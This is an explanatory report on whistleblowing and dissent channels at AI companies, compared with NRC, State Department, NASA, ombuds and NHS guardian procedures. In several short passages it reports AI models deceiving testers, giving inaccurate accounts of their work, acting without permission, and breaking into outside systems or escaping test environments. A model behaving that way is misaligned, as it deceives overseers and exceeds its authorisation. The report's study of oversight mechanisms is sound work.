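The Responsible Scaling Officer investigates by default, though the engineer can choose another leader. The current Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to offer at least one executive who does not report to the officer. The company must investigate promptly, document its findings and correct any breach it confirms. It updates the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach involving a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

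Reporting unsubstantiated cases to the board lets directors notice if the officer keeps dismissing complaints on the same subject. But a director who waits for the quarterly update may learn of a wrongly dismissed report almost three months late.

The officer's other duties create a conflict of interest. He approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, decides how to interpret the policy, and makes the final decision on each Risk Report together with the chief executive. The engineer would be asking him to investigate a document he had approved. An officer who combines these roles understands the rules and can correct a mistake quickly, but the arrangement works badly when the mistake is his own.

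Anthropic addresses this by requiring that at least one board member receive any report about the officer's conduct. That member could be the president, Daniela Amodei, who is a director and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The engineer might prefer a director from outside management if she were challenging a decision that the officer and the chief executive had made together, but the requirement does not guarantee her one.

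### How the safety framework sets the scope

Because Anthropic's channel is for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its scope changes whenever the company rewrites that policy. Under version 3.4, an employee could report that:

- Anthropic had gone more than six months without publishing a Risk Report.
- Executives had justified a risky decision largely by pointing to the dangers of rivals' models, without the explicit approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
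- The company had hidden parts of a Risk Report from outside reviewers merely because they were sensitive.

A launch without adequate safeguards would have breached Anthropic's original policy, but a breach is harder to establish under the current one. Anthropic now commits to delaying only models that could dramatically speed up AI research, and only in two situations. It must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong case that it is safe. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. An employee who cannot see inside rival companies has even less chance of proving that one does.

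Small edits can also change what counts as a breach. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share full Risk Reports with all staff who held regular security clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 employees, and lets it remove some information from the version that other cleared staff receive. A cleared engineer who did not receive the full report could have complained of a breach on 7 July, but not on 8 July if 200 colleagues had it. Those 200 people would be under 4% of the staff, based on that month's LinkedIn headcount of about 5,600. The change also lets the company reduce the number of people who can compare the full report with the public one and notice a misleading omission.

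Anthropic explained that some information important to its risk assessments is too sensitive to share across a growing company. The same revision added a requirement that Anthropic disclose, at a high level, where it has removed material from the public version. Employees can report a failure to do so.

Anthropic makes fewer fixed promises because it found that listing the exact controls for future models was too rigid. It now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about risk. This may produce better decisions, because nobody knows which controls the next model will need. But an employee can more easily show that a listed control is missing than that an argument is weak.

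OpenAI's channel accepts almost any good-faith safety concern, but the company doesn't promise a formal investigation. Anthropic promises to investigate every noncompliance report and tell the board about it, but its channel accepts a narrower range of complaints. An engineer who thinks a launch is unwise but can't identify a broken rule has a clearer way to report her concern at OpenAI. At Anthropic, she would have to use the company's general forum for safety concerns or persuade her managers.

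### Channels at other companies

In December 2025, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. It repeated the finding for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in January 2026. Microsoft was not among the six companies it tracked.

A company may have a reporting channel even if it hasn't published its policy. Google's code of conduct refers staff to an ethics helpline, and Microsoft has an integrity portal that accepts anonymous reports. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are listed on US stock exchanges, so they must give employees an anonymous way to report accounting problems. Mistral, a French company, is subject to European rules that require employers above a certain size to have internal channels. California's law applies to large frontier developers such as xAI.

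These general channels may accept a concern about a model, but staff trained to handle fraud and harassment may not know what to do with it. It helps to know whether a company has a separate track for AI safety concerns, who judges the technical claims, and which board committee might hear about them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published at least some of this information.

AIWI argued that companies with private policies are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI. This is plausible, since a company with an excellent policy would have a reason to advertise it. But many companies keep internal policies private out of habit, and publishing a policy doesn't show how well a company follows it.

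### How anonymous reporting works

The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and promises to tell few others, while the recipient of an anonymous report doesn't know who made it. OpenAI offers both options and shares what it learns from reports only with a limited number of people who need to know.

An employee usually makes an anonymous report through a form on an outside firm's website, which typically gives her a case number and a password. She can log in again to read and answer the investigator's questions, and the company knows her only by the case number. At OpenAI, investigators can use the line to ask for more information or a meeting, and she can refuse.

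Two-way messaging makes anonymous reports much more useful. If the engineer writes that a model failed a test "last week" and the investigator finds three tests from that week, an investigator who can't ask which one she meant might examine the wrong test and close the case. The engineer can also use the messages to correct a misunderstanding before the company reaches a conclusion, but each answer she gives may reveal more about her.

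The technical risk comes from metadata, which is information about a message other than its content, such as the time it was sent or the internet address of the sender's device. OpenAI states that it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity" when someone reports anonymously through the line. This assurance covers the reporting system, but an employee can leave traces elsewhere. One link in the policy runs through OpenAI's internal shortcuts, and a work laptop or office network may record a visit. Files can carry their author's name, and a company can trace leaks by giving each reader a slightly different copy of a document.

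She could avoid many of these traces by using her own laptop at home. But to attach a test report, she would first have to move it onto that laptop, and OpenAI treats taking documents outside its computer systems as misconduct unless the law protects it. She may do better to describe the report and where to find it, so that an investigator can retrieve it.

Companies can also protect anonymous reporters by forbidding staff to look for them. In 2024, OpenAI prohibited its personnel from trying to identify anyone who used the line anonymously. The 2026 policy omits that prohibition, though it promises to respect requests for anonymity in safety cases and still bans retaliation. The prohibition may survive in another internal document. If it does not, employees have lost a protection that the assurance about metadata does not replace, because a manager can guess who wrote a report without any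 technical data.

Protection also varies by country. OpenAI promises staff covered by its EU appendix that it will share a reporter's identity, or details that would reveal it, only with authorised personnel unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure. In South Korea, the company warns that it may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment. AIWI criticised the policy for putting the consent requirement only in the EU appendix, which leaves employees elsewhere unsure whether they have the same protection.

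### How a report's content can identify its author

Even if the reporting website is perfectly secure, a report can reveal who wrote it when only a few people know the information it contains. At a hypothetical company with 3,000 employees, someone reports anonymously that a new model failed a particular test and that the team plans to launch it anyway. Forty people work on the team, six of them saw the result, and two of those six had already objected to the launch in a meeting.

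| What the reader can infer | Possible authors | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| The author works for the company | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| The author knows the team's work | 40 | 2.5% |
| The author saw the test result | 6 | 17% |
| The author had objected before | 2 | 50% |

The last row assumes that only a previous objector would write such a report, which is too strong. Suppose instead that each of the two objectors is five times as likely to write it as each of the other four. Each objector then has a 5 in 14 chance (about 36%) of being the author, and there is a 4 in 14 chance (about 29%) that neither of them wrote it.

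A manager who feels sure that one of the objectors made the report would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. If he stopped inviting both to meetings, he would punish at least one person who had not used the line. Anonymous reporting can therefore expose colleagues to suspicion, particularly those who have objected openly.

OpenAI's advice that employees escalate unaddressed safety concerns "through discussion and collaboration" makes this problem worse. An employee who follows it will usually have argued her case to her team before she uses the anonymous line, so the people she wants to hide from already know her view. The advice is still sensible, because most technical doubts are easier to settle in conversation. But someone who expects to need anonymity would have to choose it before she first raises the concern.

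She can make herself harder to identify by leaving out details. If she writes only that the team's tests are weak, any of its 40 members could have written the report. But OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague, and the details needed to confirm a claim often point to the person who made it.

Investigators can reduce the danger by asking the team for every test result from the past month, so that the request doesn't reveal which one the report mentioned. They can also paraphrase the complaint, since managers may recognise a colleague's writing style. The reporter could ask someone outside the group of six to file the report, though she would then have to trust that person with her secret.

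Anonymity can make retaliation harder to prove. An employee who claims retaliation generally has to show that the person who punished her knew or suspected that she had made the report, and a manager who guessed correctly can deny that he suspected her. An employee who reports under her own name has a clear record of when the company learned of her concern. If she reports anonymously, she may have to identify herself to use the company's protection against retaliation.

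### Independence and appeals

Every internal channel depends on company employees. In its assessment of OpenAI's 2024 policy, AIWI objected to the legal team's large role because company lawyers have a duty to protect the company, not the reporter. AIWI welcomed OpenAI's move in 2026 to give the compliance team the central role, but found it unclear how independent that team is of legal, HR and executive interests. In its EU appendix, OpenAI designates the compliance team as an impartial function but does not say whom its members answer to.

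OpenAI says it chose compliance staff to handle concerns because they can track each one, bring in the right experts, keep the review moving and tell the reporter what happened. These are good reasons to put one team in charge, but that team also decides whether a safety concern goes any further. If it concludes that the proper people made the decision, the directors may never hear that an employee disagreed. Anthropic, by contrast, has to tell its directors about every noncompliance report.

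Neither OpenAI's policy nor the Responsible Scaling Policy describes an appeal. AIWI noted that a reporter at OpenAI has no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee if she disagrees with the compliance team's answer. Companies could reasonably object to a right of appeal that suspended every contested launch, because one persistent employee could hold up any product. A weaker right would avoid this. For instance, a reporter could be entitled to put a one-page objection before the board committee, which would be free to ignore it.

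An OpenAI employee dissatisfied with the answer can still go to an outside authority without telling the company first. Consulting an independent expert is harder because OpenAI forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, citing the importance of its technology to US national security. She could describe her worry in general terms, but an expert who cannot see the test may be unable to tell whether she is right.

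AIWI also criticised OpenAI for publishing nothing about how it monitors the reporting system or whether it regularly informs the board about the system's use. Anthropic has committed to internal and external reviews of its noncompliance policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy also requires an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. These reviewers could find that the officer ignored a report or that the board never heard about it, but they would not assess whether he was right to reject a report, because the review covers only procedure.

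## Challenging a decision to launch a model

An employee who thinks a launch is unwise often has no breach to report. If the company ran its tests, its advisers reviewed the results and the chief executive approved the release, she can only argue that they misjudged the risk. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". But well-meaning people can debate a launch properly and still release a dangerous model.

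Internal reporting channels exist mainly to find out whether someone broke a rule. Even on OpenAI's track for AI safety concerns, a reviewer can close an objection without judging whether it is correct. Few people understand a new model well enough to judge such an objection, and many of them helped decide to launch the model.

Employees also have little time to object, because an objection loses much of its value once the model launches. The company can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, and a late objection achieves almost nothing.

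### The path from test results to release

Many companies don't explain who can stop a launch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for risk governance was 20%, although a company that adopted the best practices in the group would have scored 75%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could decide carefully and still score badly.

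OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more specific. OpenAI published the current structure in April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach that May. An employee could try to influence a launch at four points:

| Step | What happens | What an objector can try |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Staff report on the model's dangerous capabilities and on how well the safeguards work | Dispute a method, ask for another test or challenge how colleagues read a result |
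| Safety advisory review | The Safety Advisory Group recommends deployment, asks for more evaluation, or calls for stronger safeguards or different conditions | Give a member new evidence, or suggest that the group consult an outside expert |
| Executive sign-off | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides and accepts any remaining risk | Persuade an executive whom the decision-maker trusts |
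| Board committee | The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it | Ask the compliance team to pass the objection on |

The advisory group has less power than its place in the process suggests. Executives appoint its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Executives can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". This power stops a few advisers from blocking a product by never finishing their review, and makes clear who is responsible for the decision.

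The board committee is more independent of management. In September 2024 it gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can demand reports, but its members can ask about a dispute only if they know it exists.

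Employees may have more influence if they object early, when a model takes less work to fix. In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the change would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. The drawback is that the head of safety now answers to someone who is also responsible for research progress.

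Challenging the public launch may also be too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so while OpenAI was testing them. An engineer worried about a model escaping control would need to object before colleagues start using it, and there may be no launch meeting at that stage.

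### What staff may see

Under the Preparedness Framework, employees may request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can therefore find out whether executives followed the advice. This right is valuable because employees outside the project would otherwise have to rely on rumours.

A summary may not be enough to support a technical objection. An employee who reads that a model scored below the threshold for dangerous hacking ability also needs to know whether the testers gave the model one attempt or a hundred. The framework sets no deadline for the summary and doesn't say that it will include the views of advisers who disagreed.

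The framework does contain some specific promises that objectors can check. For example, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. An employee who finds that OpenAI skipped one of these steps can report it as noncompliance.

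### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Some US government agencies have written procedures for employees who think a lawful decision is wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has two. According to NRC guidance, employees use the non-concurrence process while a position is still in draft, and file a Differing Professional Opinion to challenge a position the agency has already established. An objection raised before a model launch is closer to non-concurrence.

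NRC (2023) sets out how a Differing Professional Opinion works:

1. The employee or contractor first discusses the disagreement with a supervisor.
2. If that fails, the employee submits a form. Programme staff assign it to the head of an office or region, or to a deputy.
3. A panel of employees who know the subject reviews it. The person who submitted the opinion takes part in setting up the panel.
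4. The panel reports its conclusions, and the senior manager gives the employee a decision with reasons.
5. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official, or to the commissioners themselves if the office reports directly to them.

The NRC's goal was to decide within 135 business days and settle any appeal within another 77, or about ten months in total. An employee who wants to stay in the background can have a manager act as a surrogate and receive the decision for her.

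Some disputes are over before a review can finish. One of two emergency diesel generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona exploded during a test. The reactor's licence allowed it to run for 10 days with one generator, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extended this to 21 days and then to 62. NRC staff formally objected to the extensions. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC’s Decision Making*, a critical post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, described the agency's answer as "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong". A review lasting 135 business days could not have changed what happened during those 62 days, though it could have influenced how the agency handled the next request.

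Michael Peck, another dissenter and formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed an opinion in 2013 arguing that the plant was operating outside its licence because of newly studied earthquake faults. The NRC rejected both his opinion and his appeal in 2014, but people above his own managers gave him a reasoned answer. OpenAI doesn't promise that in its policy.

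The NRC prohibits reprisals, but its staff have worried about them. The agency completed a study of reprisal and chilling effects in 2018 and drew on it when revising the procedure in 2023. The revised rules also provide for collecting figures on reprisal allegations.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its deadlines. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), it now aims to finish a non-concurrence in 11–15 business days, down from a typical 59, and a Differing Professional Opinion in 11–21. Two trials of the faster non-concurrence process took an average of 7.5 business days. Managers now rank each dispute by its importance for safety, check whether the agency has already answered it, and free the assigned staff from other work. The agency says reviews will be just as thorough, but two trials are too few to show that.

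### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could send objections to foreign policy directly to senior leaders in Washington. An employee writes a message, alone or with colleagues, and the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house advisers, passes it to the secretary and other senior officials. Under the department's published rules, the staff should acknowledge the message within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The rules prohibit reprisals but provide no appeal.

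The channel's risks became clear in its first year, when Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, forwarded a message in which 20 colleagues protested against US silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon did not change his policy, and his administration recalled Blood, who later said he had suffered for his dissent.

Later dissenters also rarely changed policy. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government. Their message leaked, and Secretary of State John Kerry met some of them, but President Obama did not order the strikes. In 2017, about 1,000 State Department employees backed a message against President Trump's travel ban, and the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or leave. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the city could fall soon after US troops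 left. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he had read the message and replied to it, but Kabul fell in August.

These are the best-known messages, and many of the others remain secret, so it is hard to say how often the channel has changed a policy. But its record suggests that a guaranteed reply does little to change a decision that a president has already made.

### NASA's dissenting opinions

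NASA's procedure grew out of the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers wanted images of possible damage to its wing, but managers did not pursue them. An employee who disagrees with a decision can now come to agree with it, support it despite disagreeing, or formally dissent.

If she dissents, she and the people she disagrees with write a joint memo that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's reasoning and recommendation. The next level of management decides and records its decision. If she is still dissatisfied, she can appeal level by level up to the NASA administrator. The rules require prompt handling but set no fixed deadline. When time is short, the parties can argue the case orally and write it up afterwards.

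Writing the memo together helps both sides find out what they disagree about. An objector and a product lead might agree that a model tried to deceive testers in 4% of trials, and disagree only about whether monitoring would catch such attempts. An executive could judge that narrower question much more quickly.

NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, opposed the July 2006 launch of the shuttle *Discovery* because foam from the fuel tank might damage it. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They put their objections on record but did not press further, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* returned safely, although one safe flight doesn't show that the risk was small.

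O'Connor kept his post and Scolese later rose to a higher one. But Charles Camarda, the head of engineering at NASA's Johnson Space Center, told colleagues shortly before the same flight that he had lost his job after refusing to give up his place on the mission's management team. NASA called it a reassignment. He had not gone through the formal procedure, so his case is better evidence about the agency's culture than about the procedure.

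| Procedure | Who must reply | By when | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC Differing Professional Opinion | Head of an office or region, or a deputy | 11–21 business days since March 2026, as a goal | To the top staff official or the commissioners |
| State Department Dissent Channel | Policy Planning Staff | Normally 30–60 working days | None |
| NASA dissenting opinion | The next level of management | Promptly, with no fixed number of days | Up to the administrator |

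### GPT-4 in India, 2022

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had heard that after the board learned of the test, it did nothing to stop a wider release.

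Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed this beforehand. It said that the tests were small and that the board gave approval later.

The review in this case came after the test had begun, so neither test results nor staff objections determined the outcome. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, an OpenAI director learned about the breach from an employee who asked about it after a board meeting. A right of dissent would have been of little use beforehand to employees who did not know the test was happening.

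### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush tests for catastrophic risks to meet the company's launch date. One person said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The team completed the tests in about a week.

An OpenAI representative acknowledged that the schedule was tight but said that the team had done the tests properly. The Sun Journal reported that staff had begun "dry runs" a few weeks earlier and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the model arrived. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said that the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

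If the tests had turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result could therefore have changed which version customers received, but probably not the launch date. This fallback was sensible, and it undercuts the claim that the tests were only for show. But the launch date determined how much testing the team could do, and staff complaints did not change the date. In August OpenAI published its assessment, which rated the model's overall risk as medium. Its rules at the time allowed a launch at that level.

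### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

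OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for describing its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Jain also said a model that gives up less easily when it meets an obstacle may be more likely to exceed its instructions. Astra had improved on laziness, so someone had to decide whether that improvement mattered more than the shortfalls.

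OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 came a day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company under commercial pressure should not make such decisions alone. He also noted that OpenAI planned to build later models on the same base.

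Test results seem to have decided this case, since OpenAI and the press cited them. But researchers first had to report those results as serious, and managers had to listen. It is not publicly known whether any executive wanted to launch anyway. If none did, the case shows that bad results can stop a launch when leaders accept them, but it reveals little about what happens when an employee and the leaders disagree about what the results mean.

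### What a written right of dissent would add

An AI company could adopt a simple version of these procedures. Before a major launch, any employee with relevant knowledge could submit a short objection. The responsible executive would reply in writing within, say, three business days, and the board committee would get both documents. The launch would go ahead on schedule unless the executive or the committee delayed it.

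At OpenAI, an objection made under such a right would go straight to the board committee, without the compliance team having to pass it on. It would also leave a dated record of what the company knew, which would be fairer to people whose warnings about small risks look mistaken when nothing goes wrong. If objectors had to state how likely they thought the harm was, the company could later compare many of these estimates with what happened.

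The usual objection is that formal dissent slows work. The *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), by the US think tank Nuclear Innovation Alliance, accepts that the NRC must listen to dissenters but argues that this must not consume disproportionate resources. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that the agency had been slow to settle them. However, staff used the two procedures at most about ten times a year, while the agency made thousands of decisions. The main problem was how long each dispute took. Even the NRC's trial average of 7.5 business days is longer than the week OpenAI spent testing GPT-4o, so an AI company would need a faster procedure or one that starts earlier.

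Tactical objections are a more serious worry at an AI company. An employee might object to every launch because she opposes building powerful AI at all, or object to a rival team's launch just to delay it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each objection delays a launch by three days at $5 million a day, and that a correct objection would prevent $1 billion of harm. The $15 million cost is worth it if the average objection has more than a 1.5% chance of preventing that harm. If nine out of ten objections are tactical and worthless, the tenth needs more than a 15% chance.

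A company can discourage tactical objections without judging anyone's motives. It could refuse to consider the same argument twice without new evidence, as the NRC now does. It could also require a joint memo like NASA's, in which an objector has to identify the facts in dispute. Objectors also have less to gain from filing a weak objection if objections don't automatically delay a launch.

Leaks and lawsuits could weaken the procedure too. The Syria message became public, and a leaked objection to an AI model could reveal the model's weaknesses to hackers. Company lawyers may also discourage written objections because someone harmed by the model could use them in court. If employees soften their objections for that reason, the directors will receive a record that understates the danger.

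A right to object is also of little use if using it ends a career. OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, though it says the dismissal was unrelated to her objection. A company that adopted a dissent procedure could let a colleague or manager submit an objection on someone's behalf, as the NRC does. It could also have someone outside the objector's chain of command review any later dismissal or poor appraisal.

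## Ombudspersons, guardians and other confidants

An employee has to know what she wants to say before she can file a report or an objection. Many doubts are never formally raised because the employee is unsure whether she has found a real problem and doesn't want to start an official process to find out. A confidant lets her talk the doubt through first.

Suppose an engineer notices that the system monitoring her company's AI agents has raised fewer warnings since an update. If she writes to an integrity line, the company opens a case and classifies it. An ombudsperson would instead ask what she saw herself, what she heard from others, and whether there could be an innocent explanation. The engineer might realise she needs one more figure from a colleague before she can tell whether anything is wrong. The ombudsperson would then go through her options, from asking the system's designer to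 writing to a board committee, and explain what each would reveal about her, though she could still decide to do nothing.

Few ombudspersons could judge the technical claim themselves, but they can help the engineer separate what she knows from what she suspects and find someone who can check the claim.

A confidant may also notice a pattern that no single employee can see. If five engineers on different teams each tell an ombudsperson that a manager cut short a safety review, each may have too little to file a report. The ombudsperson can tell the chief executive, without giving names, that people in several parts of the company have made the same complaint. Hotline staff could spot the pattern only if several of the engineers had filed reports. But as with anonymous reports, if the complaint comes from a very small group, others may still be able to work out who made it.

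### The four principles of ombuds work

The International Ombuds Association, the profession's membership body, bases its standards on independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. Its *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community* (2026) sets the existing rules beside proposed new wording, which keeps all four principles. The association asked members to comment on a final draft by 16 July 2026.

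| Principle | What the standards require | What follows for an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The ombudsperson reports to the highest possible level, runs her own budget and holds no other post that compromises her | Human resources and the legal team cannot direct her, though the company still pays her |
| Impartiality | She has no stake in the outcome and does not advocate for anyone | She will help an employee think through an argument but will not make it for her |
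| Informality | She makes no business decisions, conducts no formal investigations and keeps no permanent confidential records | The conversation is off the record, but she cannot stop a launch |
| Confidentiality | She protects the identity of those who consult her and what they tell her | She acts on a concern only with permission, or in a way that hides who raised it |

The principles depend on one another. An ombudsperson who also investigated complaints would have to keep records, which managers or courts could then demand. The American Bar Association, a national organisation of US lawyers, considers it nearly impossible for a compliance officer to be independent enough to serve as an ombudsperson, because compliance officers have to report and act on what they hear.

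The existing standards bar permanent records that contain confidential information, but a proposed change would bar only those that identify people. An ombudsperson could then keep anonymised notes, which would make it easier to notice the same complaint coming back after two years.

Confidentiality also has exceptions. An ombudsperson may disclose what she hears if she believes there is an imminent risk of serious harm. This exception could be hard to apply at an AI company. It probably covers an agent that is breaking out of its test environment today, but not a forecast that next year's model could help terrorists. An engineer would do well to ask how the ombudsperson interprets the exception before describing her concern in detail.

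### Limits of legal privilege

In the United States, courts generally cannot force a lawyer to reveal what a client said when seeking legal advice. Ombudspersons do not have such dependable protection. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) lists four possible grounds for keeping their conversations confidential: a privilege recognised by judges, a 1996 federal law on dispute resolution, various state shield laws, and an express or implied contract with the person who sought help.

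To claim the privilege recognised by judges, an ombudsperson has to persuade a court of four things:

1. The speaker believed that the conversation would stay private.
2. The relationship between them depends on confidentiality.
3. Society considers the relationship worth fostering.
4. Disclosure would damage the relationship more than it would help the court reach the right result.

An ombudsperson who claims a legal privilege to keep her conversations with staff confidential has to prove on the facts of each case that it applies, and some jurisdictions have no rule that allows courts to recognise such a privilege. Suppose a model causes a disaster, the victims sue, and a court orders the ombudsperson to describe any warnings she heard from staff. She might have to choose between breaking her promise of confidentiality to staff and risking punishment for contempt of court.

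The ABA resolution includes a model law that would protect these conversations, with limited exceptions. The ABA's delegates adopted it unanimously on 9 February 2026, according to the International Ombuds Association, and the two organisations have formed a taskforce to plan how to promote it. The model law has no force until a state enacts it.

Even a strong privilege wouldn't always help the employee, because it belongs to the ombudsperson and the employee cannot waive it. The existing standards also assume that people who use the service have agreed not to call the ombudsperson as a witness. An engineer suing her employer for retaliation therefore couldn't count on the ombudsperson to confirm that she had raised a concern.

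### Why the company may not officially know

The law often treats a company as knowing about a complaint, or having "notice" of it, once someone authorised to receive it has heard it. Under the standards, an ombudsperson is not authorised to receive notice for the company unless a law expressly requires it. If she were, she would have to pass on what she heard so that the company could respond, and employees could no longer talk to her off the record.

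An employee who confides only in an ombudsperson hasn't given the company a complaint to investigate. If her manager later sidelines her, the company can argue that it didn't know she had complained. The ombudsperson can tell her where to file a formal complaint. An employee who wants both advice and a record should talk to the ombudsperson first and then write to someone authorized to receive complaints for the company.

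### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) has used named confidants on a large scale for about a decade. In 2015 Sir Robert Francis, a barrister who had led the public inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital, reported that the NHS did not always encourage or support staff in speaking up, and that patients and workers had suffered as a result. His recommendations led to Freedom to Speak Up Guardians and the National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported them.

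More than 1,500 guardians now work in the NHS, private healthcare companies, hospices and national bodies, according to the National Guardian's Office (*Annual Report April 2025*, 2026). They support people who raise concerns, help them get a timely answer, and help employers find out what discourages staff from speaking up.

The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) covers nine financial years, each ending in March:

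| Year | Cases | Anonymous | Perceived detriment for speaking up | Patient safety or quality | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 17.7% | 5.1% | 32.0% | – |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 | 12.2% | 4.6% | 28.8% | – |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 12.6% | 3.4% | 23.0% | 85.3% |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 | 11.7% | 3.1% | 18.0% | 84.6% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 10.4% | 4.2% | 18.8% | 85.3% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | 9.4% | 4.0% | 19.4% | 83.2% |
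| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 9.5% | 4.0% | 18.7% | 79.8% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 11.6% | 2.9% | 17.8% | 79.6% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 12.4% | 2.9% | 17.5% | 75.9% |

Guardians handled more than five times as many cases in 2025/26 as in 2017/18. Some of the growth came from organisations outside the main NHS, but the number at NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, also rose, from 15,089 in 2019/20 to 33,609. As in the hospitals Edmondson studied, a higher count does not necessarily mean more problems.

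In about seven of every eight cases in 2025/26, the person raising the concern was willing to tell the guardian who they were. This suggests that many people will give their name to someone they trust to keep it confidential. But staff who insist on anonymity may avoid guardians, and the share of anonymous cases has risen since 2022/23.

The 2.9% figure for detriment is the share of cases in which someone told a guardian that they had suffered for speaking up. Some of the other 97% may also have been punished, because a manager might retaliate months later and the employee might not go back to the guardian.

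Staff mostly bring guardians problems with other people. In 2025/26, 41.3% of cases involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour and 40.7% involved workers' own safety or wellbeing, with some cases counted in more than one category. The share about patient safety or quality has almost halved since 2017/18, although the number of such cases nearly tripled to 6,618. Researchers studying the role found that the usual concerns differed from those its designers had expected. They suggested that guardians may be more useful for helping people with smaller worries work out what their concern is and what to do about it than for supporting people who have witnessed clear wrongdoing. If an AI company appointed a guardian to hear concerns about dangerous models, many of the concerns raised would probably be about colleagues' behaviour.

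The share of people who would speak up again has fallen by almost ten percentage points since 2019/20. Only 2.8% said in 2025/26 that they would not. Most of the fall reflects a rise in "I don't know" answers, from 6.5% to 14.3%. Much of that rise came in 2025/26, when the office introduced a new records system, so part of it may reflect how guardians recorded the answers. The office received only 10,387 responses for 37,770 cases, and people who had a bad experience may have been less likely to reply.

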